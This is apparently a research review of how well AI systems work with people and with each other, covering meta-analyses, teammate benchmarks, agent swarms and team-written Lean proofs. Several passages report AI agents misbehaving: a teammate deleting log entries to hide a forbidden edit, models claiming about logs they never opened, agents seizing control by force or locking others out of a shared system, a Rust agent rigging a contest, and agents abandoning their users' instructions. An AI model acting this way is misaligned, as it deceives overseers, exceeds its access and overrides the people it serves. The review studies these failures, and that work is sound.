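When one member of the team is an AI system, researchers use two standards for success. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a combination that beats the person alone, and "synergy" for one that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. For example, if a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and 80% with an AI system, the combination shows augmentation. But if the system alone is right 90% of the time, there is no synergy, and patients would do better with the system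 alone.

The meta-analysis combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' $g$.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People performed considerably better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two working alone did better than the combination. The combination outperformed both when the person was stronger (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

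Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the difference. In both, people saw the AI's answer before making the final decision. The last column assumes that people and AI make mistakes independently.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | At least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

Both groups did better with the AI than without it, but only the bird-watchers also did better than the AI alone. They did almost as well as anyone could by choosing between their own answer and the AI's. The people judging hotel reviews would have done better by accepting every suggestion from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't.

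A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied. AI has become much stronger since 2023, so it probably now outperforms people on more tasks. If the same pattern holds, more of these combinations will do worse than the AI alone. The outlook is better for open-ended work such as writing, where the combination scored 0.19 above the better of the two, although that estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and the true difference could be zero.

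The stricter standard isn't always appropriate. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the AI can't legally work alone, so it is more useful to measure how much the AI improves the doctor's decisions. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, and combining them may help most on those tasks.

### Giving people a chance to learn

People need practice to learn when to trust an adviser, and most of the experiments gave them little. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, and only ten of the papers included conditions in which people found out whether each decision had been right.

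The combination scored 0.12 above the better of the two with this feedback and 0.17 below without it. When the AI also explained its answers, the difference was larger, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may make bad advice more persuasive if people never learn that it was bad.

Most of these estimates are uncertain, and because none of the studies varied feedback alone, those that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. Still, the average loss in the meta-analysis may be due as much to how researchers run experiments as to how people and AI work together.

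Statistically combining the separate judgments of people and AI also improves results, without anyone having to decide whom to trust. Berger and colleagues call the synergy from this method well documented. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups beat both professionals and AI systems. The professionals and AI systems made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

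### Separate scores for working alone and with AI

Some people may get more out of an AI system than others who are equally good on their own. To measure this, Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

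$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

To study collaboration, we can give each person a second ability, $\kappa_i$, which replaces $\theta_i$ when they work with AI. Suppose Dana and Eli both have a solo ability of 0, but with AI Dana's is 2 and Eli's is 0.5. On a question of difficulty 0, each has a 50% chance alone. With AI, Dana's rises to 88% and Eli's to 62%. A solo test would rate them as equals. (Riedl and Weidmann's model is more elaborate, and also allows for changes from moment to moment.)

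Riedl and Weidmann applied it to 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised scores by 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are measured against people working alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues would call augmentation. The result is consistent with the meta-analysis, which also found augmentation. If people scored 55% alone and 84% with an AI that would have scored 90% by itself, the gain would be 29 points, but the team would still do worse than the AI alone.

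Riedl and Weidmann found that solo ability and the ability to work with AI are distinct but related. People who were better at inferring what others know and think, a skill psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but not when working alone. The people who did best alone also did best with AI.

Weaker people gained the most. Part of this pattern is unavoidable on a percentage scale, because someone who already scores 90% can't gain 29 points. Adding 1.2 to ability in the formula above raises a 50% chance to 77%, but a 90% chance only to 97%.

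The researchers suggest that the field may be optimising for the wrong thing by concentrating on solo benchmarks. Their results give this some support, since the much stronger model added only six more points than the weaker one. But the stronger model was still the better partner, and two models, both now old, can't show how solo scores generally relate to usefulness.

### When the best system is the worse partner

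A system that scores lower on its own can be the better partner if people can tell when it will be wrong. Suppose 60% of a doctor's cases are routine and 40% are unusual, and she can tell them apart and is right on 85% of the unusual ones.

| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | AI alone | With the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System Y | 99% | 65% | 85.4% | 93.4% |

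With system X, the doctor can do no better than accept every answer. With system Y, she accepts the routine answers and handles the unusual cases herself, which gives $0.6 \times 99 + 0.4 \times 85 = 93.4\%$. Anyone choosing by solo accuracy would buy X. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal et al., 2021) argues more generally that developers should train a system for the accuracy of the team, even if that makes the system less accurate on its own.

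*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) studies partners that take actions instead of giving advice. It uses versions of chess in which a strong engine shares one side with a much weaker partner. The paper's engines, built for such partners, did better in these games than a leading engine that was stronger at ordinary chess.

For example, suppose one move wins 90% of the time if the partner finds the only good follow-up, and 20% otherwise. If the partner finds it 40% of the time, the move wins $0.4 \times 90 + 0.6 \times 20 = 48\%$ of games. A simpler move that wins 60% of the time whatever the partner does is better for the team, although an engine playing alone should never choose it. The stronger engine chooses moves as if its partner played the way it does, like the Hanabi and Overcooked agents that trained only with themselves.

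### Looking for a general factor in AI teams

The method that Woolley and colleagues used on people would also work on AI teams, and it would help test whether coordination is a separate ability. A general factor alone would not show that it is, because AI models differ so much in general capability that the factor would probably appear even if teamwork contributed nothing.

Suppose five team tasks each correlate at 0.8 with the members' solo scores and have nothing else in common. They then correlate with each other at $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the first factor accounts for 71% of the variation, far more than in any of the human studies above. A fair test has to remove the effect of solo scores first. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between two team tasks, and $r_{1s}$ and $r_{2s}$ are their correlations with solo scores, what remains is

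$$\frac{r_{12} - r_{1s}r_{2s}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1s}^2)(1-r_{2s}^2)}}.$$

With $r_{12} = 0.64$, the partial correlation between the two team tasks, controlling for solo scores, is zero. If the tasks correlated at 0.75, it would be 0.31, and the team scores would share variance that solo scores don't explain.

Existing data provide only limited evidence about whether groups have a general factor of collaborative ability. Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks show that some tasks suit teams better than others, but a general factor would require the same teams to do better on each task. Cooperation and coordination were almost uncorrelated in Cobben and colleagues' games, which is weak evidence against a single trait that covers both.

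The small number of distinct models limits any such study. A thousand runs with copies of one model give a precise score, but only for one team. Mixing models creates more teams to compare. Ten models can form 120 different teams of three, and each model belongs to 36 of them, nine times as many teams as each person joined in Weidmann and Deming's experiment. The same runs could therefore show whether some teams do better across many tasks and whether some models reliably improve the teams they join.

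## Does general capability carry over to coordination?

If coordination is partly a separate ability, making models more capable may not make them better at it. The argument for expecting a lag has three premises:

1. Benchmarks mostly score agents that work alone.
2. Group results depend on traits and working arrangements that those scores leave out.
3. Developers improve what benchmarks score.

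If all three hold, coordination will fall behind solo ability until developers make it a target.

The first premise is less true now that researchers have built benchmarks for groups, such as CooperBench, ALEM and HiddenBench. But *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most leaderboards and model cards (developers' descriptions of new models) still report what a single model can do.

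The problem with the second premise is that a score can predict something it doesn't measure. People's height, for example, predicts their shoe size fairly well. For the premise to hold, solo scores would have to be poor predictors of group results, as well as incomplete.

As for the third premise, developers also fix problems that hinder their own work, and some now run large teams of agents. Training for long solo tasks probably also teaches a model to plan, keep notes and check its work, which helps in a group. The argument therefore depends on the further premise that such training does little for coordination, which is an empirical question.

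### What a weak correlation can hide

Yadav and colleagues conclude that scaling intelligence alone will not solve coordination. One of their reasons is the correlation of 0.16 between chat ratings and group performance across eight models, which, as we saw, has a very wide 95% interval. To calculate that interval, we convert the correlation $r$ to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models. Here $z \approx 0.16$, and the 95% margin is $1.96/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.88$. The interval for $z$ runs from −0.72 to 1.04, which converts back to correlations from −0.61 to 0.78. With eight models, only a correlation stronger than 0.71 would count as statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it about three times in four.

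A narrow range of ability can also hide a real link between general capability and coordination. Height predicts very well who can reach the top shelf among a mix of adults and toddlers, but it predicts little among adults who differ by three centimetres, because arm length and effort matter more.

Suppose each extra point of solo ability adds one point to a group's score, and everything else that affects the score has a standard deviation of 10 points. If ability has a standard deviation of $s$, the correlation is

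$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 10^2}}.$$

| Standard deviation of ability | Correlation with group score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 |

The models Yadav and colleagues tested were all in wide use in 2025 and may have been fairly close in ability, yet their groups scored anywhere from 6% to 79% of the ceiling. Small differences in ability can't explain that spread, so something other than rated ability must have made a large difference. One example is that o3 withheld information.

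Chat ratings and model size are also loose measures of capability. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found that model size did not predict success in its one-shot games.

### Nineteen models as teammates

The best correlational evidence for carry-over comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested 19 newer models on 240 tasks. Each model worked in a team of two to five. A scripted teammate created a problem, for example by holding back a decisive fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut, and a program checked the outcome. A model's overall score was the average of its scores on the eight aspects of teamwork that the tasks covered.

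Each model also tries every task alone, with all the facts. Only the tasks it solves this way count, so a model can't score badly as a teammate just because the problem was too hard for it.

Even so, the overall scores correlate at 0.92 with an index of general capability (95% interval 0.87 to 0.97), but at only 0.76 with chat ratings. Yadav and colleagues' choice of ratings may therefore have weakened their correlation too.

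The table shows scores on four of the eight aspects for five of the models.

| Model | Overall | Sharing and seeking information | Taking initiative | Resisting unsafe pressure | Handling conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77% | 94% | 73% | 98% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 92% | 72% | 93% | 8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60% | 52% | 52% | 94% | 10% |
| Grok 4.7 | 56% | 24% | 23% | 94% | 45% |
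| gpt-oss-120b | 19% | 9% | 0% | 59% | 16% |

Handling conflict doesn't follow the pattern. Across the 19 models, scores on it correlate at about −0.36 with the average of the other seven aspects, though with so few models the true correlation could be zero. In the conflict tasks, a teammate demands a worse split of some supplies and threatens to walk away. The five strongest models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs and then accepted the worse split in 81%. This is less of a failure than it appears from the scores, since the deals still had 95% of the best possible joint value.

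A correlation of 0.92 across such a wide range also does little to help someone choose among the best models. Models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. The differences grew when Wu and colleagues enlarged the teams. In one task, each teammate submits some code and a test log, and one teammate has deleted log entries to hide a forbidden edit. In 74% of runs with sixteen teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about every log. They never did this with one or four teammates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time.

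Having one model reason for longer changes less at once than replacing it with another model. Wu and colleagues did this with six models, and five of them gained between 2.7 and 5.7 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7. More reasoning raised initiative by 8.4 points on average, but it made models give in more often in the conflict tasks. General reasoning seems to help agents notice what a teammate needs, and to help less with acting on it. In 62% of the failures of the five strongest models, the model had already recognised the problem, compared with 46% for all the models. (That doesn't mean that stronger models fail to act more often. They miss fewer problems, so failures to act make up more of what is left.)

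### Swarms that build a game

Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. In August 2026, Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Changes that agents proposed to the code took effect only after someone merged them into the main version.

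Anthropic tracked the fraction of proposed changes that the swarm merged and the amount of code sharing. For one agent and one file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote, and an agent's score is an average over its files, weighted by its own contributions. Suppose an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another. Its score is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18,$$

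which is low because it did most of its work in a file that was nearly all its own.

| Models | Changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large swarms | Agents edited the same files, and their changes clashed |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 opened 980 proposals and closed few of them. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the agents avoided clashes by rarely editing each other's files. Keeping to separate files can itself be good coordination, so Anthropic may be too harsh in treating it as a way around the problem rather than a solution. It fails only if the parts don't fit together or several agents build the same thing.

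All of the games were bad. They ran too fast for human players and had confusing interfaces, so their quality is not a useful way to judge which approach was better. Sonnet 5's agents shared more, which shows that they could work in the same files without blocking each other, but not that this produced a better game. Sonnet is not Anthropic's most capable line of models, so its success here suggests that something in its training mattered beyond general capability.

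Rules made little difference in this experiment. Anthropic tried telling the agents only to form teams, telling them which kinds of team to form, and appointing one agent as chief executive. But these rules were about who does what, and none of them changed how the swarm checked or merged its code.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

The trend across model generations is clearer in Anthropic's experiment with the three agents each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. It sorted the runs by how the conflict ended: one agent imposed its will by force, two gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled.

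Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In a typical truce, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders, apologised, undid the damage and asked a person to decide.

Classifying runs by how they ended leaves out what happened earlier. In some runs with Mythos 5, one agent shut the others out of the shared system and later restored their access. These runs count as truces, but during the lockout, people relying on the system might have seen little difference from a run that ended by force. Anthropic says that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

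In several runs, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by holding a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up their users' instructions because of a contest those users had never agreed to, when asking a person would have been safer.

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence. The truces hardly support this conclusion, since the newest model settled almost every conflict. But they don't refute it, because each new generation of models differs in training as well as intelligence.

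### Proofs that take a team

The strongest case that general capability carries over to coordination comes from teams that have finished very large projects. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. They proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

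In their first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after they began using Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of how all the statements depend on one another, so that an agent can see what is ready to prove next. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files and lets agents search for results they can reuse. This result favours the view that rules matter most, since the agents failed on their own and succeeded when their work was better organised.

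In November, 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, proved the theorem again without the Prove2Me platform (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, and no researcher steered them.

Meanwhile, the company Axiom Math had taken on the much longer proof that mathematicians have found all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a complete version in Lean.

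| | Fermat, September | Fermat, November | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Human direction during the work | Occasional, from one researcher | None | Engineers and mathematicians |

Any team writing these proofs had to manage many dependencies. If coordination were a fixed weakness of language models, it should have shown up in projects with tens of thousands of linked parts.

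### Direction, division and checking

Human direction explains part of the success, but a different part in each project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and the agents started from a blueprint. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, one of which required a different route to a key theorem. Staff and outside experts were available to help with such problems, so this project doesn't show how well the agents would have coordinated alone.

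The thousand agents in November began with a lot of such help, though they had none during the run. Anthropic gave them the final theorem, 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions those statements needed, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof. Anthropic also appointed one agent as lead and the other 999 as helpers, and sent the lead 19 automatic reminders to keep going.

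The speed is also partly due to the number of agents. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours is 28,700 agent-hours, while fifty agents working for 11 days would be about 13,200. But the November team used roughly 2 billion output tokens, only a third as many as the other team, which suggests that its agents worked more efficiently.

Proofs are also unusually easy to divide. Once everyone has agreed on the exact statement of a theorem, one agent can use it while another is still proving it, and the first doesn't need to know how the proof works. The programmers in CooperBench couldn't work as independently, because a feature could pass its own tests and still break when merged with another.

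Automatic checking may matter most. Suppose each of 29,500 theorems had a 99.9% chance of being right. About 30 would still be wrong, and the chance that none were would be

$$0.999^{29{,}500} \approx 10^{-13}.$$

With Lean, an agent finds out at once that its proof has failed and can try again before anyone builds on it. No one has to judge whether a teammate is mistaken or lying, which was the difficulty with the scouts. But Lean can't check whether a statement is the one mathematicians care about, so Anthropic separately compared its statement of Fermat's theorem with the one in the standard library.

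Even with this help, the agents still had to divide up statements, avoid duplicating work and keep track of a changing plan. The September team at first failed at these things, although Lean was checking its proofs too. The November team succeeded with a plain database, which is good evidence that a newer model can replace some of the organisation an older one needed. The evidence would be better if Anthropic had also run the older model with the same milestones, lemmas and database, because these aids may have made the task easier for any model. The proofs also don't show how agents would do without a common owner. *Prove2Me* (2026), the paper on the platform, lists as unsolved how independent agents can share lessons and how to keep out malicious contributions.

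### Rewarding agents for what they add

Developers can train for coordination instead of waiting for it to improve by itself. The first difficulty is choosing what to reward. He et al. tested several rewards on small Qwen models that search a collection of documents for statements that contradict each other. Precision is the share of the group's reported contradictions that are real, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the group reports. The results are for four agents.

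| Training reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 6% |
| Each agent's own success | 12% | 6% |
| The team's score, the same for every agent | 15% | 8% |
| Each agent's Shapley share | 58% | 9% |

Training agents on their own success cut the group's precision by almost two thirds, a small but direct demonstration that optimising individual scores can harm a group. An agent with this reward gains by reporting doubtful finds, while the group pays for the errors. If a real find adds 1 point to the group's score and a false one subtracts $c$ points, a claim that is true with probability $q$ helps the group only when $q - (1-q)c$ is positive, or

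$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$, agents should report only what is more likely true than not.

A single team score includes that penalty but doesn't show who caused it. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the score according to what each member adds. For two agents it is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(AB) - v(B)\right],$$

where $v$ is the score that a set of agents would earn. Suppose both agents report the same real contradiction and A also reports a false one, with $c = 1$. Then $v(A) = 0$, $v(B) = 1$ and $v(AB) = 0$. The team reward gives both agents 0, but the Shapley value gives A $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and B $+\tfrac{1}{2}$, so A has a reason to stop making false claims.

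### Do the gains reach new tasks?

He and colleagues also had groups learn from their own discussions. A group works through hidden profiles, and an automatic check keeps mainly the opening messages in which an agent states all its private facts. The next generation of the model trains on these messages, and its discussions supply the examples for the following generation. Nobody gives the models the right answers. The table shows how far each generation scored above or below pass@n at equal cost, in percentage points, on 196 hidden profiles it had not trained on.

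| Model | Before training | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −25 | −3 | +16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | +20 | +28 |

The larger model's second gain came from using fewer tokens; its accuracy stayed the same. A control trained again on the original model's messages did much worse than the second generation, so the improved discussions were themselves useful training data.

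The best evidence that this training improved coordination rather than general ability comes from the 9B model in a freer form of debate. After the first round of training, its agents were no more accurate alone, but their groups gained 17.7 percentage points on tasks that the agents could solve alone both before and after training. In a longer series on hidden profiles, five generations raised group accuracy from 51% to 89%, while agents working alone stayed below 18%. Training agents on their own solo work, with the same limits on data, helped much less.

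Gains in coordination can also carry over to individual ability. On planning puzzles in which every agent saw the whole problem, the group's success rate rose from 61% to 95% over four generations, and a single agent's rose from 42% to 77%. Some of this improvement probably came from shorter reasoning, because far fewer answers reached the length limit.

The gains on He and colleagues' own hidden profiles carried over to those in HiddenBench, which were written by other researchers. The two sets are similar, since both reward agents for stating their private facts early. For the card game Hanabi, He and colleagues trained a separate series of models, whose scores rose from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25. They don't report whether a group that had learned to pool facts was any better at Hanabi, or whether the trained agents worked well with unfamiliar partners, which was the older Hanabi bots' weakness.

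General capability can sometimes match specialised training. Tessera and colleagues trained small networks from scratch in their survival world, ALEM. After a billion steps of practice, the best network earned 17.6% of the coordination rewards in the hardest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% after reading the rules, with no practice.
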